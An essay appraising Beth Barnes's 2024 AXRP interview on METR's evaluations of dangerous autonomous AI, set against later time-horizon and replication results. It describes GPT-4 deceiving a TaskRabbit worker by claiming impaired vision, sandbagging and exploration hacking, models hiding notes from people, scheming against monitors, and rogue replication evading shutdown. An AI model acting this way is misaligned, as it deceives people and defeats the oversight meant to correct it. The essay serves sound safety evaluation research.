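# Beth Barnes on AXRP in 2024: what she expected of dangerous autonomous AI, and what happened

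## The interview and its picture of AI in mid-2024

Beth Barnes is an AI safety researcher and the founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the most advanced AI systems could cause serious harm. Daniel Filan hosts AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, a series of long interviews about existential risk from AI. Barnes was his guest on the 34th episode, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, which came out on 28 July 2024 and runs two hours and 14 minutes. They discussed how to tell whether an AI system is capable enough to be dangerous, and what its developer should do if it is.

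Barnes gave no year or probability for the arrival of dangerous capabilities, so nobody can score the interview as a dated forecast. Later events can only bear on her assessment of the models available at the time, the order in which she expected dangers to appear, and her claims about what would follow if a model had certain capabilities.

The interview was recorded some weeks before it was published, probably between the last days of May and the middle of June 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the leading models. Filan mentioned OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing staff from criticising the company, as news of the past month, and Willison (2024) posted about them on 17 May. Filan also brought up a comment Barnes had posted about her own agreement under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post with a note added on 1 June.

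Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which she left in summer 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Her evaluation work there began in talks with the researcher Paul Christiano and grew into a team called ARC Evals. In December 2023 the team became an independent nonprofit and, according to METR's list of updates, took the name METR. Barnes moved to head of research in April 2024, and METR's biography of her now lists her as founder and CEO. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

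In mid-2024 METR was a small team. Most of its people built tests, with a growing interest in whether models could do AI research, and Barnes put policy at about a tenth of its work. METR was not an inspector, although many people thought it was. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. METR described those tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to publish its findings. Barnes told Filan that companies had also supported METR's research in ways she could not fully discuss. She may therefore have seen somewhat more than the public record shows, but the only early access she described in any detail was to GPT-4.

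### From a feared event to a task

Barnes used "evaluation" to mean a test designed by working backwards from a threat model, which is a concrete account of a specific way an AI system could cause serious harm. An evaluation also included rules for running the test and for judging how much reassurance a good result provides. A benchmark in machine learning, by contrast, is usually a set of questions with known answers.

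Her example was a model that keeps copies of itself running without human help. To get computers, it might have to find criminal groups willing to rent it servers while a government tries to prevent this. No tester can let a model deal with real criminals, so somebody has to write an analogous task that a program can set up, run and score repeatedly, which loses some of the realism. The most faithful version might be a single project that takes several weeks and uses thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. But the result of a single run could be luck, so METR wanted many shorter and cheaper tasks. Ideally it would then reduce these to a plain data set about the hard steps alone, with questions such as whether a given move is the right next one.

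Barnes argued against starting with the data set, even though it is much cheaper, because people are bad at guessing which part of a job is hard for a model. The questions that are quick to write or to collect from the internet also tend to be the ones that models master first. A medical exam is a fairly good guide to how good a doctor a person will be, but a much worse guide for a model, because its strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

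Some tasks serve as red lines, meaning that a result fixed in advance would call for serious protective measures. One candidate was whether a model could make an AI system run faster by as much as a top research engineer could in a day. Such tasks are hard to get right even when people are the ones being tested. An engineer from Anthropic who tried one scored zero after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that did not work. The score was a poor measure of the engineer's ability, and a model's score could be misleading for the same reason. Red lines were also central to METR's policy work. METR had urged AI companies to state the conditions under which they would stop building larger models, and when Filan asked how to improve the existing policies, Barnes mainly asked that companies make those conditions clear.

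A low score is reassuring only if the model was showing its full ability. Elicitation means getting the model to show that ability through better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). The opposite risk is that testers contribute their own ingenuity and then credit the model with it. Barnes's remedy was to develop the prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. Filan gave the example of 50 worrying tasks, with 10 used to work out the methods and the other 40 used for the test.

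### The GPT-4 test

Barnes's team could not follow that rule with GPT-4. OpenAI had invited it and other outside testers to try early versions of the model before the release in March 2023, but the team could not fine-tune any of them. It wanted to know whether GPT-4 was capable of what it later called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), METR's follow-up paper, describes a system capable of ARA as one that can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

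Barnes described the procedure in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. The testers gave the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself. They watched where it failed, asked whether slightly different tools would have got it past that point, supplied those tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its web browser, describing pages and clicking or typing as the model instructed. Sometimes a person also picked the most promising of several options the model produced, or corrected one particular kind of mistake and let the run continue.

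Barnes admitted that some of this was a hack to fix by hand what the team believed fine-tuning would fix. It also made the test more informative. If a model fails every task because of one weakness, and engineers will probably fix that weakness within months, the testers learn nothing about what else would stop it. Barnes told Filan that GPT-4 had seemed "very far" from being able to do these things, because each time the testers patched one weakness, it failed in some other way.

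The test became famous for an episode that had little to do with this finding. GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and pretended to be a person with impaired vision. Filan recalled that the testers had first hinted to GPT-4 that the worker might be useful. Barnes said the team had been "messing around" and had never thought of it as a significant result.

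In the follow-up paper, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, each a language model joined to a program that lets it run commands and use tools. Three ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks that the team had chosen to be easier than ARA itself. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on simple tasks such as finding a password in a file system or placing a phone call through an online service.

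In the hardest run described in the paper, a GPT-4 agent had to use a fraudulent email to obtain the Harvard password of a student who had agreed to take part. The agent wrote a plausible invitation but made three separate errors. It researched a different person of the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and finally got stuck clicking the wrong element on a hosting company's sign-up form. The paper's conclusion was that the agents were far from capable of ARA, which seems fair, since they failed at tasks easier than ARA.

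Filan proposed that if a model cannot do frightening things even when testers cheat a little to help it, this puts a soft upper bound on its ability. Barnes agreed, but distinguished between help that adds a margin of safety and help that makes up for a particular weakness that is about to disappear.

The bound was uncertain for several reasons. Without fine-tuning, the testers had to assume that OpenAI had trained the model sensibly and that they were prompting it in the right format, because a model can seem far less capable when the format is wrong. They had also never tested the version released to the public. OpenAI wrote in its documentation, which METR later quoted, that the final version had a longer working memory and better problem-solving, and that ARC would have to test that version with its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge it reliably. When Kinniment and colleagues compared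 an early GPT-4 with the released one, the released one completed a few more of their tasks. Testers can also patch only the weaknesses they notice. METR made patching part of its written guidelines in 2024 and warned that testers may miss a fixable weakness or wrongly dismiss a real failure as fixable.

The result therefore holds well for ordinary users of GPT-4 in 2023, who could not fine-tune it, but less well for a thief with a copy of the model and the money to train it further. Kinniment and colleagues declined to offer any assurance about the next generation of models.

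### The trend up to 2024

By the time of the interview, people had been trying to get more out of GPT-4 for over a year. Barnes saw fairly large gains, which she attributed to OpenAI's continued training of the model after its release. She had not seen anyone find a single prompting trick that transformed it.

In March 2024, METR (2024) published an experiment that tested AI agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions. A simple agent built on the raw GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, completed 5%. The same simple agent built on OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30%. METR's best agent gained about as much when it moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the figure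 from 30% to 38%, but the increase could be due to chance.

The developer's training improved performance a great deal, while the software built around the model added little, which loosely fits what Barnes told Filan. But she was talking about improvements after GPT-4's public release, and part of the jump from 5% to 30% came before it. METR had also spent only a day or two on getting the raw model to perform, so the 5% is probably too low. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained, especially for anyone with full access to the model.

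Barnes's second piece of evidence came from her team's testing of GPT-4 before its release. The team forecast how soon users would get the model to do things the testers had thought it could not do. Users' progress fell at the low end of those forecasts, so the team had erred on the side of caution. Barnes gave no numbers, so an outsider cannot tell how wide the forecasts were.

The test also relied on two smaller predictions, because the testers had to decide which failures not to count. One was about web browsing. Barnes's team was confident that somebody would soon build tools to let models use websites. OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT almost at once, in March 2023, and when *Asterisk* mentioned them that June, Barnes agreed that the capability had arrived. Models took longer to use such tools well. Several of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested had a real browsing tool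 but still got stuck in loops on web pages or made up information they had failed to find. By March 2024, browsing was a standard tool for METR's stronger agents, but Barnes still acknowledged in her interview with Filan that websites might remain a hurdle for a long time.

The other prediction was about the early GPT-4's habit of referring to text that was not there. The testers corrected this by hand whenever it appeared. Barnes supposed that the habit came from training on web pages with missing images or passages. She reasoned that a model's internal workings must differ between summarising a real passage and making one up, so a little training should remove the fault. By 2024, she said, the problem had mostly gone, apart from an occasional case in which Claude invented a user. She was less sure about false statements that a model can avoid only by judging how much it knows.

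Even so, she told Filan that she had not totally ruled out that the right tricks would make GPT-4, or a model not much more advanced, far more capable than anyone thought. She had the impression that people were using only a small fraction of what the models could do. Each month that users tried hard and found no dramatic improvement made large undiscovered capabilities less likely, but she knew of no systematic way to rule them out.

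She worried much less that the models were hiding their abilities on purpose. Models in 2024 would give up on tasks they could do, or ask a question of a nonexistent user, and Barnes took these for ordinary failures of elicitation. Deliberate sandbagging, where a model does badly on a test so that people will trust it, would have required GPT-4 to plot within the computation that produces a single word or part of a word. That is far more than it could manage when it reasoned at length in writing. It would also have meant that its weaker predecessors had been plotting too, or that the ability had appeared in one sudden jump, and she found both implausible.

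Barnes would have been reassured by finding a skill that any dangerous project needs and that a model cannot learn even when trained on examples. Her candidate was judging whether a plan is still promising or it is time to start again. As far as she could see, though, in most cases a model given a reasonably large set of examples would do about as well as people. METR had tried for a while to build a test for such a skill, but found it hard and moved on to other work.

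## What Barnes expected to come first, and how sure she was

Six of the things Barnes told Filan are specific enough for later evidence to count for or against them, though she never gave him a list of predictions.

1. Once AI substantially speeds up AI research, other dangers may follow quickly. A company whose models do much of its research could reach any other worrying capability sooner than it had planned for. If its security was poor, a thief could steal the model and get there too. METR was therefore working a lot on tests of AI research. Barnes was confident that things would be "getting crazy" once models could speed research up this much, but said only that the other dangers might arrive really quickly.

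She also thought it was a "type error" to call AI research acceleration a threat model, because faster research does no harm by itself. It leaves less time to prepare for the things that do cause harm, so she would use it to work out how early a company has to stop. Some of her colleagues at METR saw this slightly differently, and she conceded that the distinction was a little pedantic.

2. Agents that can gather resources and coordinate their copies become dangerous before models that work under tight constraints. Barnes was looking for the easiest way for a model to do something really destructive, which need not be the way that accounts for most of the risk. A model does not have to be cleverer than people for this. It can work fast, run in many places at once and be hard to shut down. This was METR's reason for testing ARA. Barnes thought that the earliest threats would tend to involve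 this sort of independence, though "not necessarily all of them".

3. Mass persuasion is unlikely to be the first route to disaster. Models in 2024 ran as separate copies that knew nothing about each other. To carry out a persuasion campaign, each copy would have to be extraordinarily persuasive and also able to pick a sensible strategy alone, or else guess correctly what all the others were doing. Developers might also train models to leave each other notes in a form that people cannot read. Barnes thought it "relatively unlikely" that a model could do a lot of damage before it could make plans, accumulate resources and learn from its copies. She added that persuasion was hard to test, and that somebody needed to spell out these threat models in more detail.

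A specialised biology model might be an exception. Barnes told Filan it seemed quite plausible that somebody could use a model like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to make a far worse bioweapon than they could otherwise, but said she might not know enough about it. Such a model would not need to plan or gather anything, because the person would do that. METR was not covering this risk at all.

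4. Deliberate sandbagging was implausible in the models of 2024 and would become more plausible. At most, Barnes could imagine GPT-4 doing worse on frightening tasks out of some vague sense that it was a nice AI. A model that cannot reliably call up an ability when it needs it is much less of a threat.

Her concern for the future was exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works among the things a model tries, so there is nothing to reward if the model refuses to try. Barnes guessed that models could already do this if somebody told them to. Testers can respond by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task done well, which should bring out the ability. That fails if the task is so far beyond people that nobody has examples, or if the model does it in a way nobody else knows. Gradient hacking is harder than exploration hacking, because the model would have to control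 its own thoughts so precisely that even training on correct examples did not change it as intended. Barnes expected this to come much later, and hoped that AI systems better than people at safety research would exist by then.

5. Warning signs will be ambiguous, and red lines too vague to settle what to do. This worried Barnes more than a model that deceived everyone perfectly, and she put it more firmly than anything else on this list: she said she knew that suspicious things would turn up. If a model does badly after training, it may be resisting, or the engineers may have set up the training wrongly, and the two can look alike. She feared that nobody would have said clearly enough beforehand what counted as suspicious and when to stop.

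The companies' policies gave some grounds for this. Barnes thought Anthropic had made fairly hard commitments to stop scaling under stated conditions. She had read OpenAI's section on security as a promise of good security, without a commitment to stop if it fell short. METR had earlier hoped for a more prescriptive standard for everyone, but the companies differed too much. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting sensitive data, and OpenAI did not. A common rule would have been either full of exceptions or far too strict, so METR settled for each company setting its own limits.

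6. Tests lose their power to reassure once a model can improve itself or explore its own abilities better than the testers can. When testers report that a model cannot design a bioweapon, they mean that they tried many ways of getting it to and failed. A model with billions of dollars and many copies of itself could try far more ways than they did. Kinniment and colleagues had argued in 2023 that after ARA, testers would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years, including training more advanced successors. Barnes presented this as a consequence of the capabilities and did not guess when a model would have them.

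Developers would then need other evidence. Barnes expected them to rely for a while on tests of whether their safeguards could contain a model that was trying to do harm. Once people could no longer check a model's work well enough to rely on those tests, developers would need to test whether the model was trying to do harm.

### The argument for testing replication

Filan summed up the case for ARA tests by saying that it is easier for an AI to be dangerous when unconstrained, so dangerous unconstrained AIs will come first. Barnes accepted the summary. In that form, the argument is close to a truism. Whatever a model can do with a fixed budget and no memory, it can also do with money, notes to itself and a thousand copies, so more freedom can only lower the level of skill at which it becomes dangerous.

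But an ARA test measures whether a model can get that freedom for itself. A model that cannot acquire resources might still be very dangerous once somebody supplies them. Barnes partly allowed for this. In her scenario, a small, reckless group gets hold of a model and tells it to take over all the computing power it can, and after that the damage no longer depends on what the group could do itself. The argument therefore assumes that people who would misuse a model cannot provide what it lacks, which is a reasonable assumption about a small group but a weak one about a government.

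Barnes's expectation also depended on the assumption that large numbers of AI agents with the skills of ordinary experts would be dangerous. She suspected that the world is safe partly because terrorists and rogue states cannot easily recruit many clever people, but she was unsure how much its safety depends on this. If it depends on this only a little, many agents with roughly human skills might be more of a criminal nuisance than a catastrophe. Kinniment and colleagues thought that even ransomware, blackmail and paying people to commit crimes could do significant harm on a large enough scale.

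The agents must also hold on to their computers. METR later analysed this scenario, calling it "rogue replication", and Longterm Wiki's summary says the agents evade shutdown and might grow to the equivalent of millions of people. That many agents would need a great many chips, and governments and cloud companies could cut off most of their supply, probably getting better at it with practice. Replication looks much more dangerous if the agents can also improve themselves, and Barnes combined ARA with AI research when she explained why tests would stop being reassuring.

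People also disagree about what replication involves. METR's definition, set out by Kinniment and colleagues, does not require a model to be able to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they wanted the threshold to hold even if someone had already leaked the weights. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, covers stealing the weights, obtaining resources, copying the model onto new computers and staying there for long periods. A model that could not break out of its developer's network might therefore meet METR's definition but not RepliBench's. Which definition matters more depends on how well the developer guards the weights.

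The argument gives a good reason to test ARA early but, as the biology exception suggests, it does not show that a model which fails the test is safe. METR also had practical reasons to test ARA. One test could give evidence about many dangers at once, and Filan pointed out that machine-learning specialists can write tests of machine-learning research without hiring experts in another field. Barnes wanted other organisations to test for biological and chemical dangers, but worried that they would ask a model once, without giving it tools or time, and conclude that it was incapable.

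### How much warning a test gives

Barnes thought an alarm would be useful even if it went off only when a capability had arrived, because the harm would not all happen at once. She thought an earlier alarm, which left a buffer, would be better. A company needs that buffer before it starts a very large training run, while it can still decide not to spend the money, and again once the model is finished, since people may discover how to get more out of it.

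She illustrated this to Filan with made-up numbers on a ten-point scale of capability. In her example, a model needs level 5 to do a great deal of useful alignment research (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and level 6 to carry out an elaborate scheme against the developers. Monitoring and other constraints lower a model's effective level by two points. A level-5 model under constraint therefore acts at level 3, which leaves a buffer of three points before it could scheme. A model would need to reach level 8 to scheme despite the constraints.

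But a model acting at level 3 cannot do level-5 research either. If the constraints hampered all its work equally, the company would need a level-7 model to do the research, and that model would act at level 5 under constraint, one level short of what scheming requires. The full buffer exists only if the constraints hinder scheming and mostly leave research alone. Barnes had something like this in mind. The model would do its useful work by reasoning at length with plenty of tools, while the developers tried to make particular kinds of reasoning harder.

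The buffer would also shrink if the monitoring worked less well than the developers hoped, or if scheming required less ability than level 6. Hidden ability would shrink it too, because a model that testers place at level 5 might really be at level 6. And if AI was doing much of the research, developers might cross the remaining three points far faster than the previous three.

Barnes described two ways to set a buffer. Testers can fix a red line, estimate how much margin they need and place the alarm that much lower. Or they can build the hardest test they are confident a model would pass before becoming dangerous, and make it less cautious as they learn more. She also suggested giving the model a set amount of help, such as hints or a task already split into parts. The gap between succeeding with that help and succeeding alone would serve as the buffer.

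### Why she gave no dates

Filan never asked Barnes for a date by which she expected dangerous autonomous AI, and she had no sound way to work one out. When he asked how well people understood the size of buffers, she mostly described research that still needed doing. The biggest obstacle was the lack of a good scale for dangerous capability. Researchers could already forecast how well a larger model would predict text from the web, but nobody knew how that related to risk. A useful scale would have to reach dangerous levels of capability, and a step would have to mean the same anywhere on it.

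One candidate was how long a task takes a human expert, or how much the expert's work costs. Barnes mentioned a simple model of why longer tasks might be harder, in which an AI system has some chance of failing at every step. If that chance is always p, the system completes n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. With a 1% failure rate, it completes a 69-step task about half the time, and halving the failure rate doubles that length to 138 steps.

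She also mentioned a version in which the system can repair its mistakes. If each step creates more repair work than progress, the system never finishes a long task. Once that reverses, it might finish tasks of almost any length, so a small improvement could make a very large difference. A forecaster who chose the wrong version could be wrong by years.

No one knew whether a test written for one danger measured that danger or mostly showed whether the model could "put one foot in front of the other", as Barnes put it. She also deliberately limited how far ahead she looked, because she expected to have little useful to say about the time after AI systems had done far more thinking about these problems than she had.

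### What she added in 2025

In February 2025 Barnes recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. METR now had a scale for measuring AI capabilities, and she was willing to discuss timelines in years. She estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about two hours and that it was doubling roughly every six months, with a plausible doubling time of three months to a year.

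Wiblin had been assuming that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would begin within seven years, and said that two years would not surprise him. Barnes called those numbers very reasonable. She suggested that one way to date the start was by when models supply 90% of the research effort. She thought that in seven years a model could do work that would take an expert in everything a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is ten doublings from two hours. Ten doublings take five years at her central rate, two and a half at the fastest and ten at the slowest, so seven years is well within the range.

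Later in the interview she agreed that self-improving AI within two years, by early 2027, would not be surprising. She found a 1% chance of it within six to nine months "pretty plausible". She was explaining why people should be alarmed, not giving her best guess at when it would happen. She argued that what matters is whether anyone can be very confident that it will not happen.

She also told 80,000 Hours that she usually put the chance of things broadly going well, with humanity capturing most of the value of the future, at 50/50. The bad outcomes included war, catastrophe and AI takeover, but also slower failures that might not be an obvious disaster for people alive today. When METR first worked on company policies, it aimed to keep the overall risk of catastrophe below 1%. Barnes no longer thought the world was on course for that, and said METR should perhaps concentrate on reducing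 the risk from something like 30% to 20%. When Wiblin asked whether 30% was her own estimate, she replied with the 50/50 figure.

Barnes now made a stronger claim, that the ability to do AI research was approximately sufficient and approximately necessary for really dangerous things to happen. She thought it was roughly sufficient because a company could automate its research, with nobody outside watching, and quickly reach capabilities it was not equipped to handle. It was roughly necessary because the first very dangerous models would probably lack some of the abilities needed for a takeover, and would have to improve themselves to get them. She still did not regard this as the final threat model.

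A listener asked whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. Barnes agreed that this was a key bottleneck, but thought cheap AI labour could get more out of the same chips, for instance by making code run faster and ending unpromising experiments early.

Her view of sandbagging had changed more. In 2024 she had relied on models needing to reason in writing, where people could see it. OpenAI had since released o1, which reasoned at length before answering, and had hidden most of that reasoning from outsiders. Barnes still thought o1 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. But testers who could not read the reasoning would get the same result from a weak model as from a dangerous one pretending to be weak.

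She had also become more specific about warning signs, and now expected a period in which models were clever enough to scheme but not to hide it. She feared that developers would see signs of serious misbehaviour, wonder whether they were noise, train the model to stop, and then carry on much as before.

Barnes gave a starker warning in May 2026. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes her as writing that humanity was likely on track to develop AI systems capable of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, "quite possibly within the next few years". She was describing what such systems could do, and gave no probability that they would do it.

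## What tests of later models show

Barnes told Filan that there was no "good y-axis", meaning a scale for measuring dangerous capability. METR later used one of the measures she had suggested, the time a task takes a human expert. In March 2025 it published a metric called the time horizon, which is usually the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

Her simple error model shows why task length might be a sensible measure. It assumes that an agent fails at each step with the same probability p. The agent completes half its tasks at a length of n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) steps, so cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to 693. If developers reduce the failure rate by the same proportion every year, the length grows exponentially. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is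 always about a third of the 50% length.

Real agents are less regular than this, because length is only part of what makes a task hard for them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a measured horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a constant chance of failing at each step, its success rate on each of these tasks would have been between about 40% and 63%.

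### How METR measures time horizons

By early 2026 METR was using 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. Some came from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that people typically made about four attempts at a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

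METR first develops the agent's prompts and tools on a separate, smaller set of tasks, the rule Barnes's team could not follow with GPT-4. The agent then attempts each test task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by cheating.

METR fits the curve ln(s / (1 − s)) = α − β log₂(t) to the results, where s is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A larger α means a more capable agent, and β is how much the agent's log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). With made-up values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and time in minutes, it is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same agent's 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

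The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. METR also warns that a two-hour task would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. An experienced employee might need much less time.

Barnes had wanted a step on the time scale to mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it does not. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, fitted it to 26 AI systems, and better predicted results they had held back from the fit. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the line was nearly straight. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although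 both are tenfold increases. This affects any comparison with 2024, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o both had horizons in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth in horizons.

Another weak point is that METR treats each human timing as exact, although some rest on very few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, rising by 28–47% when failed human attempts were also counted. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

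Barnes wanted a scale of dangerous capability with a threshold marked on it. METR's time horizon has no such threshold, and a long horizon on software tasks does not show that a model could, for example, find criminals willing to rent it servers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

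### From minutes to a working week

METR first reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published a revision with more tasks, including 31 lasting eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had human timings for only five of those 31.

The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131 (range 107 to 161), and for models since 2024 it fell to 89. The same models appeared to improve faster because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

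| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

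The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress was speeding up.

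By 5 March Cotra thought this was much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough. But Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in the test that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

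She also doubted that the measure would mean much at that length. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can split a month's project fairly well. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and give the others pieces of a far larger project. Barnes's second error model, in which an agent that repairs its mistakes fast enough can finish almost anything, leads to a similar conclusion. Cotra expected that such delegation probably would not fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

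On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A longer set of tasks followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Barnes co-authored, reported the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main figures: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

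METR's March 2025 estimate of the doubling time was seven months, not the four months that press accounts of the update attribute to the original chart. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023. The new doubling time, about 110 days, lies between METR's January estimates for growth since 2023 and since 2024, so it looks more like a continuation of the recent pace than a further acceleration.

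A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below her guess in March. The new tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind, so neither comparison is exact.

The interview with Filan came out 28 months before the update. Over that time, horizons would have grown 16-fold if they doubled every seven months, or about 220-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of mid-2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's 2026 tasks. That would have become 80 minutes at the slower rate and 18 hours at the faster one, both shorter than the reported horizon of a working week.

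The starting point matters a great deal, though. 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview, *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, put the best models at an hour, up from about 30 minutes seven months earlier. The interview was recorded in February 2025, so the earlier figure applies to July 2024. From there, the slower rate leads to eight hours and the faster one to 110 hours, and the working week falls between them. These are later calculations, not forecasts Barnes made in 2024, when the measure did not yet exist.

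Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks models can complete in real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than such charts suggest.

### Research tasks and judgement

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures something close to one of Barnes's candidate red lines, how much a top engineer can speed up an AI system in one day. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

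That is a large gain from changing the model alone. But the gain was for people working with AI, and Barnes's red line was about what a model could do on its own. The result also compares one model with another, so it does not show how either would compare with a top engineer.

Models did worse in November on tasks where a program could not check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply when success can be checked quickly and automatically. The choice of a research direction cannot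 be checked that way, and a company would have to automate this part of research before its models could work without people.

METR had seen something similar in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic released it. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Barnes had hoped to find that models couldn't learn a similar kind of judgement, but further training might fix a poor result on one task.

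The 38 tasks were meant to give a quick upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, but the model did too well on them to provide one. In 2023, GPT-4's failures on fairly easy tasks had been reassuring. METR could not offer the same reassurance for Mythos 5, and said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use. METR still judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the test, the trend from earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

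This resembles Barnes's sixth claim, that tests eventually stop providing reassurance, but METR ran short of difficult tasks well before it had shown that any model could improve itself or outdo its testers. Barnes had also told Filan that she expected trouble because hard tasks take a long time to build and check, and need scarce experts. That explanation fits METR's shortage better.

A low score would have raised the question of whether the model had sandbagged on purpose, which bears on her fourth claim. A model has to work out that it is being tested to do this, and Barnes told Filan that testers could measure how much a model knows about its own training and situation. As models get better at recognising tests, a failure becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a success without cheating still shows that it has it.

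### Replication

Tests of replication are relevant to her second claim, that agents able to gather resources and coordinate their copies become dangerous first. In 2025, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on RepliBench, their set of 86 replication tasks in 20 families. They concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

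The models could already do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves. They could start copies on rented cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and steal model weights where security was simple. They struggled to pass service providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

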